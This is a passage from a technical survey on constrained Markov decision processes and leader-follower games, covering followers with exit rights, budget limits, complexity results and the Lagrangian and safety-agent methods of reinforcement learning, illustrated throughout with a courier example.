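Zhang and colleagues give an example with seven states. Chance first sends the process through one of two states, and the routes then meet in a state where the leader chooses between two actions. One action earns her 1, and the other earns her nothing but is better for the follower. One route imposes a loss on the follower, and he will take it only if the leader compensates him after the routes meet. With memory, she compensates him if he took that route and takes her reward if he took the other, earning 1/2 on average. Without memory, she has to treat both cases alike. If she randomises evenly, his onward utility on the route with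 the loss is −1/2, so he leaves. To keep him without memory, she has to compensate him every time, and she earns 0.

The policy needs memory even though the follower ignores the past. By the time the routes meet, he has already taken his loss and would stay for either action. The leader has to remember the loss because she promised to compensate him for it when he could still refuse it. This requires commitment, since she would prefer to break the promise once the routes meet.

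In their other example, the leader chooses just once, and again only one of the two actions earns her anything. If she were certain to take it, the follower would leave. If she chooses by flipping a fair coin, his onward utility is exactly 0 and she earns 1/2 on average. The only deterministic policy that keeps him earns her 0.

### Computing the best policy

Planners usually solve an ordinary MDP backwards, finding the best value of each late state and using those values to choose actions in earlier states. When the follower can leave, one value per state is not enough, because the leader may have to promise him more in a late state to keep him in an earlier one. The algorithm in *Planning with Participation Constraints* therefore computes a curve $f_s(u)$ for each state $s$, which gives the leader's highest value from $s$ onward when the follower's utility from $s$ onward is exactly $u$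 and he never wants to leave later.

The curve for the end of the process is a single point, with 0 for each player. For an earlier state $s$ and an action $a$, the algorithm splits the promise among the possible next states:

$$g_{s,a}(u)=r_L(s,a)+\max\Bigl\{\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,f_{s'}(u_{s'})\;:\;r_F(s,a)+\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,u_{s'}=u\Bigr\}.$$

The method finds the best split by starting with the lowest promise in every next state, then raising promises wherever the leader gains most, or loses least, per unit. This greedy rule works because the curves are concave, so each further unit promised in a state is worth no more to the leader than the one before.

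The leader can randomise, so she can also reach any point on a line between points for different actions. The algorithm takes the highest curve that such mixtures can produce, then cuts off the part to the left of $u=0$, where the follower would leave. The leader's best payoff is the highest value on the curve for the initial state.

For the courier, the curves are straight lines. The next table shows them for equal shares and for an allowance paid in full on acceptance.

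| Trips left | Promises possible with equal shares | Courier's best value at promise $u$ | With the allowance already paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | $2-u$ | only $u=0$, worth 1 |
| 2 | 0 to 2 | $4-u$ | only $u=0$, worth 2 |
| 3 | 0 to 3 | $6-u$ | only $u=0$, worth 3 |
| 4 | 0 to 4 | $8-u$ | only $u=0$, worth 4 |

With one trip left and equal shares, a fast trip gives the follower −1 and the courier 3, and a slow trip gives each of them 1. The line between these points crosses $u=0$ where the courier gets 2, which is what she earns by tossing a fair coin to choose between the trips. If the follower already has the whole allowance, the fast trip gives him −2 and the slow trip gives him 0. The cut then removes the whole line except its right end, which is the slow trip.

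To carry out the best policy, the leader only has to remember her current promise to the follower. With four trips left, she promises 0. The promise rises to 1 after a fast trip and to 2 after a second, and two slow trips bring it back to 0. The complete policy may be too long to write down, because it can have a different action for each of exponentially many histories, but she needs only the part for the history that occurs.

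#### An approximation

The curves are made of straight pieces, whose number can grow exponentially from the last state to the first. To limit this number, *Planning with Participation Constraints* draws horizontal lines at intervals of $\varepsilon/n$, where $n$ is the number of states, keeps only the points where the curve crosses them, and joins these points with straight lines. The leader can still achieve every point on the simplified curve by randomising, so the follower never wants to leave. The leader loses at most $\varepsilon/n$ per state and $\varepsilon$ in all, if her reward at each step lies between −1 and 1. With $m$ actions in total, the running time is on the order of $mn^3\log n/\varepsilon$, so each further decimal place of accuracy takes ten times as long.

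Some problems can be solved exactly. Suppose a company tests job applicants whose ability neither side knows. After each test, the company can accept the applicant, reject him or ask for another test. The applicant values the job at 1, and each test costs him something. If his chance of success no longer justifies the next test, he drops out, however many tests he has taken. In every state, all options but one end the process, which keeps the curves short. The algorithm finds the exact best policy with at most $N$ tests in time on the order of $N^4\log N$.

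#### The exact method

Zhang and colleagues solve the general problem exactly without drawing the curves. They look for the policy that maximises the leader's payoff plus a weight $t$ times the follower's. For a fixed weight, this is ordinary backward planning with a single reward, except at later states where the follower's utility from then on would be negative. There the algorithm substitutes the best policy that gives him exactly 0, which it has already computed because it works from the last state to the first.

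The algorithm finds that policy for the current state by repeatedly halving the range of possible weights, which works because a higher weight never gives the follower less. On the courier's last trip, with weight $t$, going fast scores $3-t$ and going slowly scores $1+t$. Below $t=1$ the fast trip scores higher and gives the follower −1, and above $t=1$ the slow trip scores higher and gives him 1. The search closes in on 1, and the algorithm mixes the two trips evenly, which gives the follower 0 and the leader 2. This weight equals the cost penalty that left all the courier's plans tied, but the algorithm also works out which actions to mix and in what proportion.

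The halving must stop after a reasonable number of rounds. The corners of the curves are fractions, and Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on the size of their denominators. Two neighbouring pieces therefore cannot have almost the same slope. With $n$ states and $L$ bits per input number, about $5n^2L+3nL$ halvings per state are enough, or 4,240 for ten states and eight-bit numbers. The total running time is polynomial in the number of states, actions and bits.

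The method also shows what an optimal policy looks like. The leader begins with a weight of 0, so she considers only her own reward. She randomises only when the follower is about to leave, and then between exactly two actions. The action she draws determines the new weight, which never falls. She needs to remember only the current weight.

If the process never ends, Zhang and colleagues plan the first $T$ steps in this way and then switch to the policy the follower likes best. Discounting makes the later steps nearly worthless to the leader. If her rewards are at most 1 and her discount factor is 0.9, everything after step 66 adds less than 0.01 to her total discounted reward.

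The method relies on randomisation. Zhang and colleagues prove that finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard, again using the knapsack problem. In their proof, the follower takes a loss at the start and then gets at least 0 in every later state, so he never wants to leave after the first step. The problem is hard because the policy can't randomise, and it would be just as hard if the follower decided only once whether to stay.

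### Limits on what has already been spent

A car has to have fuel at every point of its journey, and an expected refill at the end doesn't help it in the middle. McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study limits of this kind. An anytime constraint requires

$$\Pr\Bigl[\,c_1+c_2+\cdots+c_k\le B\ \text{ for every step } k\,\Bigr]=1,$$

so the accumulated cost may never exceed the budget in any run. Costs can be negative, which allows for refuelling.

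An exit right depends on future costs and an anytime constraint on past ones, so they can favour opposite orders of the same trips. Suppose the courier starts with an empty tank, receives one unit of fuel before each trip, and burns two on a fast trip and none on a slow one. She can drive slow, slow, fast, fast because she saves fuel on the first two trips. She cannot drive fast, fast, slow, slow, since she has only one unit for the first trip. The follower with equal shares allows the second order and rules out the first.

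Acting well under anytime constraints also requires memory. Suppose a courier's first trip uses most of the budget or none of it, depending on traffic. A courier who remembers the cost can go fast on the second trip whenever the budget allows, while one who doesn't must always go slowly. McMahan and Zhu prove that the loss from forgetting can be arbitrarily large, even with one state, two actions and two steps. Shrinking the budget of an ordinary expected-cost policy until no run breaks the limit can lose just as much.

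Randomising no longer helps. If a random policy never breaks the limit, neither does any action it might choose, so the leader can always take the best of them. This makes the problem harder to solve, because she has to choose whole items, as in the knapsack problem. McMahan and Zhu prove that finding the best policy is NP-hard even with one state and two actions. With two or more budgets, finding any policy that keeps to them is NP-hard, so even rough approximation is NP-hard in general.

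They address this by adding the accumulated cost to the state and removing every action that might break the limit. This yields an ordinary MDP, which stays small if the costs have few digits. Otherwise, they round the costs and let the policy exceed the budget by a small amount.

*Anytime-Constrained Equilibria in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2025) extends the idea to games in which each player has their own budget. In equilibrium, no player can gain by deviating in a way that keeps every player within budget. Just deciding whether any joint policy keeps the players within their budgets is NP-hard, even for two players with opposed interests, one state and two joint actions. To see why, suppose bills arrive one at a time, and each action assigns the current bill to one of the players. If each player's budget is half of the total, they can stay within budget only if the bills split into two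 groups with equal totals, and finding such a split is a well-known hard problem.

McMahan's algorithm first discards every joint action that could immediately break a budget, and then every action that could lead to a dead end. It solves the remaining game backwards with linear programs. Its equilibria are correlated, meaning that the players may follow a shared random signal. For a fixed number of players, the algorithm runs in polynomial time if the costs have few digits. Otherwise, McMahan rounds the costs down to multiples of $\ell$, and over $H$ steps no player exceeds the budget by more than $H\ell$. The rounded version runs in polynomial time if the largest cost isn't too far above the budget, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of players.

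McMahan's *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has a more general result for a single decision-maker. It gives one polynomial-time method for limits on expected cost, on the probability of a breach and on the cost of every run, including the anytime versions of these limits. The resulting policy achieves at least as much reward as the best policy within the limit and exceeds the limit by at most $\varepsilon$.

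In McMahan's games, the rules exclude plans that break the budget, much as a CMDP excludes plans that exceed its cost limit, so no player enforces the budget by refusing. His results therefore apply to players who already have such limits and don't show whether another player's interests could enforce them.

### Limits on what is still to come

Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, come much closer to an exit right. They require that after every history that can occur, the expected discounted cost from then on is at most a threshold $\theta(s)$, which depends on the current state:

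$$V_c(h)\le\theta(s)\quad\text{for every reachable history } h \text{ that ends in } s.$$

One motivating case is a robot that reaches a narrow passage near people. A low average risk of collision, calculated when the robot set out, does not make it safe to continue if the risk from that point on is high.

To compare the four kinds of limit, we give the courier a budget of 4 under each. The follower in the exit column receives equal shares, and the threshold in the last column is 4 in every state.

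| Plan | Opening decision | Exit at any step | Accumulated cost | Expected cost to come |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fast, fast, slow, slow | accepts | stays | within 4 | within 4 |
| slow, slow, fast, fast | accepts | leaves after two trips | within 4 | within 4 |
| a coin before each trip | accepts | stays | above 4 in 5 runs out of 16 | within 4 |
| one coin for all four trips | accepts | leaves after a fast first trip | above 4 in half of all runs | 6 after a fast first trip |

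Nobody leaves in Gan and Mandal's model, but we can use their thresholds to give the follower a right to leave. Suppose he bears the costs and receives $-\theta(s)$ if he leaves in state $s$. He then stays to the end exactly when his expected remaining cost never exceeds the current state's threshold. His right to leave can therefore enforce the thresholds, as the accept-or-refuse game enforces the budget in a CMDP. As in that game, the leader must lose enough when he leaves that she prefers to keep him. Each state also needs some continuation whose expected cost is within its threshold. Otherwise, she might accept a small chance of reaching a state in which he leaves.

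#### One choice for every route

Gan and Mandal prove that finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, even if the policy may fall short of the best reward by a small constant and exceed each threshold by another. Their proof starts from a logic puzzle in which every clause in a list, such as "$x$ or $y$ or not $z$", must be true. Given a random clause, the policy picks one of its three terms and moves to a state for that term's variable. There it chooses between an action with no cost or reward and one with both.

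A term such as "$x$" earns its reward at once and uses up its threshold, so the policy must take the free action in the state for $x$. The term "not $x$" earns nothing at first, so the policy must take the costly action in that state. A memoryless policy must make the same choice however it reached the state, so its choice sets $x$ to true or false. It earns the full reward from every clause only if these values solve the puzzle.

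A policy with memory can take the free action after "$x$" and the costly one after "not $x$", so it earns the full reward without solving anything. Memory makes this problem easier, although planners usually expect it to make planning harder because there are so many histories to consider.

Gan and Mandal compute such a policy with sets instead of curves. For each state, they start with a box that contains every possible pair of expected reward and expected cost. They then repeatedly remove any pair whose cost exceeds the threshold or that no choice of action can produce from the pairs left in later states. On a finite grid of points, this process must stop, and in an example with four states and five actions it stopped after 37 rounds. For a fixed discount factor, the method runs in time polynomial in the size of the problem, $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/\delta$, and yields a policy whose reward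 is within $\varepsilon$ of the best and whose cost exceeds no threshold by more than $\delta$.

Zhang and colleagues' older method for exit rights can do part of this more precisely. They note that it also works when the lower limit on the follower's utility from each state onward differs between states. It can therefore find the best policy that stays within all of Gan and Mandal's thresholds for a fixed number of steps. Their approach to endless play should also carry over if every state has a continuation within its threshold.

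### A follower who knows more than the leader

In all of these methods, the leader knows what each step is worth to the follower. If the follower has private information, the leader has to ask him for it, and the right to leave gives him a new way to profit from a false answer.

Suppose the courier makes two trips and the follower receives 1 for each. A slow trip costs him nothing, and a fast trip costs him either 2 or 1/2, but only he knows which. The courier asks him, and plans fast then slow if he reports the high cost and slow then fast if he reports the low one. A high-cost follower who tells the truth gets −1 and then 1, for a total of 0. If he lies and stays, he gets 1 and then −1, which also totals 0. If he lies and leaves after the slow trip, he ends with 1, although neither lying nor leaving would benefit him on its own.

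*On Incentive Compatibility in Dynamic Mechanism Design With Exit Option* (Zhang and Zhu, 2019) analyses this combination when the follower's private information changes over time. In each period he decides what to report and whether to stop. One of the leader's instruments is a payment that depends only on when he stops, so she can set it without knowing his private information. In the example, a fee of 1 for leaving after the first trip removes the gain from lying. An honest follower never pays it, because he stays for both trips.

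Finding the best arrangement can be much harder than before. *On the Complexity of Dynamic Mechanism Design* (Papadimitriou, Pierrakos and colleagues, 2014) considers a seller who offers a buyer one item now and another later. At the start, the buyer knows only what the first item is worth to him. The seller may not randomise, the buyer must have no reason to lie, and he must never end up worse off than if he had stayed out. Finding the arrangement that earns the seller most is NP-hard even with two periods. For long horizons, *Automated Dynamic Mechanism Design* (Zhang and Conitzer, 2021) proves that unless P = NP, no fast method can always come within a constant factor of the leader's best payoff, even if she may randomise.

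## How hard the leader's problem is

Dibangoye and colleagues built the accept-or-refuse game as the last step in a chain of reductions. The chain starts with the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is to decide whether a round trip on a network of one-way roads can visit every town exactly once. This problem is NP-complete, meaning it is NP-hard and a proposed solution is easy to check. The chain reduces it first to a problem of reaching an exact total of rewards, then to a problem with a budget, and finally to the game.

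### From a round trip to a budget

For a finite horizon, the proof uses a one-way route instead of a round trip. Suppose there are nine towns, and the rewards for visiting them are 1, 10, 100 and so on up to 100,000,000. A traveller starts in a given town and makes nine visits, counting the first. Each digit of her total is then the number of visits to one town, because no town can get more than nine. She earns 111,111,111 exactly when she visits every town once. With $n$ towns, the rewards are powers of $n+1$. Deciding whether a policy can earn exactly a given total is therefore at least as hard as finding the route.

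The next step sets each action's cost equal to its reward, and sets both the budget and the target to the desired total $v$. A policy that earns at least $v$ at a cost of at most $v$ must earn exactly $v$, so the problem with a budget is hard too. The accept-or-refuse game then moves the budget into the follower's payoff.

If the process never ends, the traveller earns 1 each time she leaves home and nothing elsewhere, with $\gamma=1/2$. Under a memoryless deterministic policy, she always leaves a town by the same road. She therefore either comes home every $k$ steps for ever or never comes home at all. If she comes home every $k$ steps, she earns

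$$1+\gamma^k+\gamma^{2k}+\cdots=\frac{1}{1-\gamma^k},$$

which is 4/3 for $k=2$, 8/7 for $k=3$ and 16/15 for $k=4$. If she never comes home, she earns 1. Her loop includes all $n$ towns only if $k=n$, so the proof sets $v=1/(1-\gamma^n)$.

With four towns, the budget and the target are both 16/15. A round trip through all four towns uses the whole budget, and the follower accepts it because he breaks ties in the leader's favour. A shorter loop costs at least 8/7, so he refuses it, and she gets 1/15. He accepts a plan that never returns home, but it earns her only 1. She can therefore reach the target only with the full round trip.

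These differences shrink quickly as the network grows. With 50 towns, the full round trip earns only about $10^{-15}$ more than never coming home, so a leader who can tolerate a shortfall of 0.001 doesn't need to find it. So unlike Gan and Mandal's proof for limits on remaining cost, this proof does not show that good approximate policies are hard to find.

*Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles* (Feinberg, 2000) showed that the Hamiltonian cycle problem is a special case of finding the best deterministic policy under discounted constraints. The problem with a budget was therefore already known to be hard when Dibangoye and colleagues added the step from the budget to the game 25 years later.

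### What chance and memory would change

Suppose a map has four towns: home, A, B and C. Roads lead from home to A, from A to home, from A to B, from B to A, and from C to home. No road leads to C, so no round trip visits all four towns. The traveller earns 4/3 if she always goes home from A, and 1 if she always goes to B and so never returns home. No memoryless deterministic policy earns exactly 16/15, which is the correct result for a map without a round trip through all four towns.

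With memory, the leader can go to B on her first visit to A and go home on her second. She then returns every four steps and earns 16/15 without visiting C. She can earn the same amount without memory by randomising at A, going home with probability 1/5 and to B otherwise. The infinite-horizon proof would therefore fail if she had memory or could randomise. The finite version still works if she has memory, because the digits count her visits however she chooses her route, but it also fails if she can randomise.

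*Hamiltonian Cycles and Subsets of Discounted Occupational Measures* (Eshragh, Filar and colleagues, 2018) explains why randomising has this effect. Feinberg's version starts from the visit frequencies in the linear program for CMDPs and adds one equation, which fixes the discounted number of departures from home at $1/(1-\gamma^n)$. Every corner of the resulting region is either a Hamiltonian cycle or a policy that randomises in exactly one town, as the traveller does at A. Finding a corner is easy, but finding one that is a Hamiltonian cycle is hard. Eshragh and colleagues searched for Hamiltonian cycles by moving at random among such solutions, and added constraints to remove many of those that randomise.

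In the courier's game, the ban on randomising can halve what the leader earns. If the state records only that the courier is ready for a trip, and no longer which of the four trips comes next, a memoryless deterministic policy must make all four trips fast or all four slow. The follower refuses four fast trips, so the courier makes four slow ones and earns 4, instead of the 8 she can average by tossing a coin before each trip.

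A leader who can randomise can quickly find her best plan in the accept-or-refuse game. She solves the linear program for the CMDP, which gives the highest reward $V^*$ available within the budget, and compares it with her refusal payoff, so the follower adds almost nothing to the computation. The leader's problem in this game is hard only when she is restricted to deterministic policies, although Dibangoye and colleagues describe the leader's problem as hard "even when restricted to Markov policies".

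Designers who dislike randomising because it is hard to account for may be able to limit it rather than give it up. *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) describes optimal policies with memory that need only a limited number of random choices in any run, whereas a memoryless random policy may need infinitely many. The limit depends on the number of constraints.

The courier who works forever with $\gamma=0.9$ and a budget of 10 needs only one coin toss to earn 20, as much as if she tossed a coin before every trip. She tosses it at the start to decide whether her first trip is fast or slow, and then alternates. Her expected discounted cost is the average of 10.53 and 9.47, which is 10. Without a coin, she can start with a slow trip, alternate, and earn 19.47. If she also has no memory, she must make the same kind of trip every time, because there is only one state. Only slow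 trips fit the budget, and they earn 10.

A related problem has the same division between easy and hard cases. *On Minimizing Total Discounted Cost in MDPs Subject to Reachability Constraints* (Savas, Verginis and colleagues, 2021) studies an agent that must reach a target with the highest possible probability and, subject to that, minimize its discounted cost. In the paper's example, the agent can wait at no cost or move to the target at a cost of 1. If it moves with probability 1% at each step, it is certain to arrive eventually, and with a discount factor of 0.9 its expected cost is about 0.09. A memoryless deterministic agent must move at once, at a cost of 1, because otherwise it would wait for ever.

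There is no best policy in this example, because a smaller probability of moving always lowers the cost. But Savas and colleagues prove that there is always a memoryless random policy whose cost is as close as desired to the lowest possible, and that it can be found efficiently. Deciding whether a memoryless deterministic policy can meet a given cost limit is NP-complete. For small problems they find the best deterministic policy by integer programming, and for large ones they use a faster approximate method based on linear programming.

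### Followers with more to decide

If the follower makes decisions throughout the game, the leader's problem is hard even when the leader can randomise and remember. Letchford and Conitzer proved in 2010 that computing the best commitment in such games is NP-hard, even if both players see every move. Their result is better evidence than Theorem D.5 that planners need approximate methods for the general leader-follower problem, because it holds even when the leader can randomise.

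Some of these games become easy if the leader can also send the follower recommendations during play. For turn-taking games, Zhang and colleagues distinguish a mediator who draws a complete plan and tells each player their whole part at the start from one who reveals each recommended action only when the player has to take it. Letchford and Conitzer's hardness result also holds for mediators who reveal whole parts at the start.

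To see how the timing matters, suppose the follower drives one trip himself. A fast trip gives the leader 3 and him −1, and a slow trip gives each of them 1. In the morning he decides whether to come to work, and if he stays at home both get 0. The leader can fine him 3 for disobeying a recommendation. A mediator tosses a fair coin and tells him at departure whether to drive fast or slowly. In the morning he expects 0, so he comes to work if he breaks ties in the leader's favour. Once there, he obeys even when told to drive fast, because driving slowly would give him $1-3=-2$ instead of −1. The leader earns 2 on average.

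If the mediator told him the whole plan in the morning, he would stay at home whenever it included a fast trip, and the leader could then earn no more than 1.

Zhang and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm for finding the best commitment with step-by-step recommendations in games with a limited number of steps, where the players take turns and see everything that happens. The leader responds to any disobedience with the harshest punishment available, so the follower obeys as long as his utility from that point on is at least what he could get under that punishment. This resembles the constraint for a follower who can leave at any step, except that his payoff under punishment replaces his payoff for leaving. The algorithm uses curves of the two players' possible payoffs and avoids listing all their corners, much as the exact method for exit rights does.

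The running time depends on the number of states instead of the number of histories. Modeling a courier's 40 trips takes only 40 states, but there are about a trillion possible sequences of fast and slow trips. Earlier algorithms for commitment with step-by-step recommendations took a tree of all these histories as input, so a method that was fast relative to the size of the tree could still be too slow to use on a long game.

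| What the follower can do | What the leader can do | Difficulty of finding her best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or refuse once | Randomise | Polynomial time, by linear programming |
| Accept or refuse once | Take one fixed action in each state | NP-hard |
| Leave at any step | Randomise and remember | Polynomial time |
| Make decisions throughout the game | Randomise and remember | NP-hard |
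| Make decisions throughout the game, with recommendations at each step | Randomise, remember and recommend | Polynomial time if the players take turns and see every move |

### Planning forwards

The games that Dibangoye and colleagues want to solve have no mediator, and both players may act at the same time without seeing each other's choices. Planning backwards fails in these games because the leader's later choices affect what the follower does earlier. Dibangoye and colleagues illustrate this with the centipede game, in which the players take turns to stop or continue.

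| Where the game stops | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Leader stops at step 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Follower stops at step 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Leader stops at step 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Follower stops at step 4 | 2 | 4 |

The follower would stop at step 4, so a leader who plans backwards stops at step 3, where she gets 3 instead of 2. The follower foresees this and stops at step 2, so the leader stops at step 1 and gets 1. If she instead commits to continuing at both of her steps, the game reaches step 4 and she gets 2.

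She can do better still by continuing at step 3 with probability 1/3. At step 2 the follower then expects $\tfrac13\cdot4+\tfrac23\cdot1=2$ from continuing, the same as from stopping. If he continues, she expects $\tfrac13\cdot2+\tfrac23\cdot3$, or about 2.67. As in the courier's game, her best commitment leaves the follower indifferent.

The method of Dibangoye and colleagues works forwards. For each partial plan of the leader, it keeps a credible set, which contains every situation the follower's responses could have produced. A situation records the probabilities of the states and histories, from which the method can calculate what each player has earned so far. After the leader commits to continue at step 1 of the centipede game, the set contains two situations. In one, the follower has stopped with a payoff of 2. In the other, the game has reached step 3 and nobody has earned anything.

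The method assigns the leader a payoff only after her plan is complete. It then finds the situation in which the follower earns most, breaking ties in the leader's favour, and uses the leader's payoff there. This turns the game into a planning problem for the leader alone, in which each of her choices leads from one credible set to the next.

There are far too many credible sets to examine them all, so the method samples some and uses integer programs to improve the leader's choices. To justify the sampling, Dibangoye and colleagues state a theorem that similar credible sets always have similar values for the leader. The accept-or-refuse game is a counterexample. Suppose a plan already uses the whole budget, and the courier adds a third fast trip with a tiny probability. The credible set barely changes, but the follower now refuses, and the leader's payoff drops from 8 to what she gets after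 a refusal. The theorem needs a condition that rules out such jumps, and so does the bound on the method's error, because its derivation uses the theorem.

#### The experiments

Dibangoye and colleagues tested two versions of the method on five games, limiting each run to ten minutes. The leader's choices can depend on the history in one version and only on the current state in the other. The next table compares both versions with backward induction on six-step games. The times are for the history-dependent version and backward induction.

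| Game | Leader's value, with history | Leader's value, memoryless | Leader's value, backward induction | Seconds, with history | Seconds, backward induction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centipede | 4.67 | 4.67 | 1 | 3.68 | 0.17 |
| Match | 0 | −2000 | −2000 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Dec-Tiger | 120 | 120 | 120 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Broadcast channel | 5.93 | 5.93 | 5.93 | 208.6 | 0.09 |
| Patrolling | 0 | 0 | 0 | 66.23 | 0.14 |

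In Match, the follower can make a small gain by inflicting a large loss on the leader, who can later restart the game or penalise the follower. The leader can deter the follower only if the leader's choices depend on the history. With 15 steps, the history-dependent version still achieves 0, in about a minute, while the other two versions lose 5,000.

Memory cannot help in Centipede, because the current state already reveals every earlier move. Yet with ten steps, the reported value is 9 for the history-dependent version and 8.67 for the memoryless version, so at least one must contain an approximation error. Both are still far above the value of 1 from backward induction.

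In the other three games, backward induction finds the same values as the new method. In Dec-Tiger, two players try to avoid the door with a tiger behind it, and in the broadcast game they try not to transmit at the same time. The players' interests coincide in both of these games and are directly opposed in the third, Patrolling. Backward induction is much faster than the new method in the broadcast game and Patrolling.

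Two older methods, which work with lists of complete policies, timed out in every game with three or more steps. In three-step Centipede, each player has about $10^{22}$ deterministic policies. One of these methods solves a separate linear program for each of the follower's policies. The follower has only two policies in the accept-or-refuse game, so this method works well there if the program uses visit frequencies instead of a list of the leader's policies.

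None of the five benchmarks is an accept-or-refuse game, and none has a cost budget. The experiments test a planner for general leader-follower games but don't show how well it would handle a follower who enforces a cost budget.

### What NP-hardness implies now

Whether P equals NP is still open, so nobody has ruled out a polynomial-time method for NP-hard problems. Arguing that such problems take exponential time requires a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, usually the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the time needed to solve the hardest instances of 3-SAT, the logic puzzle in Gan and Mandal's hardness proof, grows at least as fast as $2^{cn}$ for some fixed $c>0$, where $n$ is the number of variables.

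The hypothesis is false, as Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, reports. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *Computational Complexity*, covered OpenAI's refutation in the last week of October. Aaronson (2026) gives the running time of the new algorithm as roughly

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{n}{\sqrt{\log n}}\right).$$

This grows more slowly than any exponential $2^{cn}$, but much faster than any polynomial. The saving is small at realistic sizes. For a million variables, $\sqrt{\log n}$ is about 3.7, so the exponent falls only from 1,000,000 to about 270,000, ignoring constant factors.

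Theorem D.5 remains valid, because a reduction does not depend on how long either problem takes to solve. A polynomial-time method for finding the best memoryless deterministic commitment would still imply that P equals NP. But combining the theorem with the Exponential Time Hypothesis no longer shows that the leader's problem takes exponential time.

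## Experiments with a trained second agent

The planning methods above need a complete model of the process. In reinforcement learning, agents have no such model and learn the value of their actions by trial and error. Several experiments train a second agent that resembles the follower in the accept-or-refuse game but can instead set a penalty on cost, change the first agent's actions, or respond with actions of its own. None of them has a second agent that receives the unspent budget and decides whether a whole plan may go ahead.

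### A buyer who can refuse

One experiment does include a follower who can accept or refuse. In *Oracles & Followers*, Gerstgrasser and Parkes (2023) changed the two-player video game Space Invaders so that players need bullets to shoot. Only the first player receives bullets, at random times and at most five per game. It can fire a bullet itself, for a reward of 0.1 if it hits, or offer it to the second player at a price of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The second player earns 1 for each hit. If it buys the bullet, the price is deducted from its total reward and added to the first player's.

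The bullet is worth slightly less than 1 to the buyer, because the buyer sometimes misses. When the seller leads, the buyer should therefore accept a price of 0.75 and refuse 1, so the seller should ask for 0.75. When the buyer leads, it can commit to refusing any price above 0.25. The seller then sells at 0.25, since it would earn less than 0.1 by firing the bullet itself. The trained agents learned the best behaviour in both cases.

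When the seller leads, the experiment resembles the courier's game. The bullet's value corresponds to the budget, the price corresponds to the cost, and the threat of refusal stops the leader from asking for too much. But the buyer only has to judge one visible price, whereas the courier's follower has to judge a plan's expected total cost. The buyer also gains almost 0.25 by accepting a price of 0.75, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when the leader's best plan leaves the follower indifferent.

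### A price on excess cost

A popular way to train an agent within a budget is to charge it for cost and adjust the price as it learns. We can describe this as a game in which the first player chooses a policy $\pi$ and the second chooses a price $\lambda\ge 0$. The first player's payoff is

$$V_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\bigl(V_c(\pi)-\nu\bigr),$$

and the second player's payoff is the negative of this. The second player gains by raising the price when the policy exceeds the budget and by lowering it to zero when the policy stays below.

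If a courier with a budget of 4 makes $k$ of her four trips fast, she earns $4+2k$ at a cost of $2k$, so her payoff is $4+4\lambda+2k(1-\lambda)$.

| Price λ | No fast trips | Two fast trips | Four fast trips | Courier's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 8 | 10 | four |
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 | any number |
| 1.5 | 10 | 8 | 6 | none |

Two fast trips use exactly the budget, so they score 8 at every price and are never her only best choice. If the second player has to set the price first, it chooses 1, which limits her score to 8. This is the most she can earn within the budget, so the game has the right value, but she can't tell from the price which plan to use. In the accept-or-refuse game, every other number of fast trips earns her less than two.

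In some CMDPs, no fixed price makes the right policy the only best one. A fixed price turns a CMDP into an ordinary MDP, which always has a best policy that is memoryless and deterministic. In the earlier two-state example, the best policy within the budget is randomized, so it can't be the only best policy under any fixed price.

The order of moves matters. Suppose the courier commits to a plan first, and the second player then sets a price of up to $\Lambda$. The price is zero for plans below the budget, so the courier earns 4 with no fast trips and 6 with one. She earns $10-2\Lambda$ with three and $12-4\Lambda$ with four. If $\Lambda$ is above 1, two fast trips are her only best plan. A price set in response to the plan therefore works much like a refusal. It also avoids the tie at the edge of the budget, because she earns 8 from two fast trips whatever price the second player chooses.

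Training usually changes the price gradually. After each round, the algorithm adds a small multiple of the excess cost:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\bigl\{0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(V_c(\pi)-\nu)\bigr\}.$$

With $\eta=0.1$ and a starting price of 0, the courier makes four fast trips in each of the first three rounds, and the price rises to 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2. She then makes none, and the price falls back to 0.8. From then on she alternates between four fast trips and none. Her average reward is 8 and her average cost is 4, but her cost in every other round is twice the budget.

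Das, Paternain and colleagues (2025), in *The Lagrangian Method for Solving Constrained Markov Games*, use this kind of alternation to solve games in which several agents share limits. In their example, two hunters decide whether to chase a stag together or hares alone, and they must spend part of their time resting. The agents play an equilibrium of the game under the current penalties for missing the limits for a fixed number of steps, measure how far they have missed them, and adjust the penalties. Das and colleagues prove that the resulting play meets the limits with probability one in the long run. The sequence of policies is also an equilibrium of the constrained game, although the policies need not converge.

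The method assumes that the agents can find an equilibrium for any set of prices. This is a strong assumption because even approximate equilibria of one-shot games are generally hard to compute. Several agents may also have no single objective to which the prices can apply. Das and colleagues note that the best prices can fail to give even the right value in games where one function tracks every agent's gain from changing its policy. The guarantee also concerns averages over unlimited time, so it doesn't apply to a courier who makes only four trips.

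### An agent that takes over or edits

A second agent can also intervene directly. Mguni, Islam and colleagues (2023), in *DESTA*, a method first published in 2021, train a Task Agent to earn reward and a Safety Agent to prevent harm. The Safety Agent sees each action the Task Agent proposes and can replace it with its own. If $L_t$ is the harm at step $t$ and $I_t$ is 1 when the Safety Agent intervenes and 0 otherwise, the Safety Agent maximises

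$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,(-L_t-f\,I_t)\Bigr],$$

where $f$ is a fixed fee for each intervention. It should intervene when this reduces expected harm, now and later, by more than the fee.

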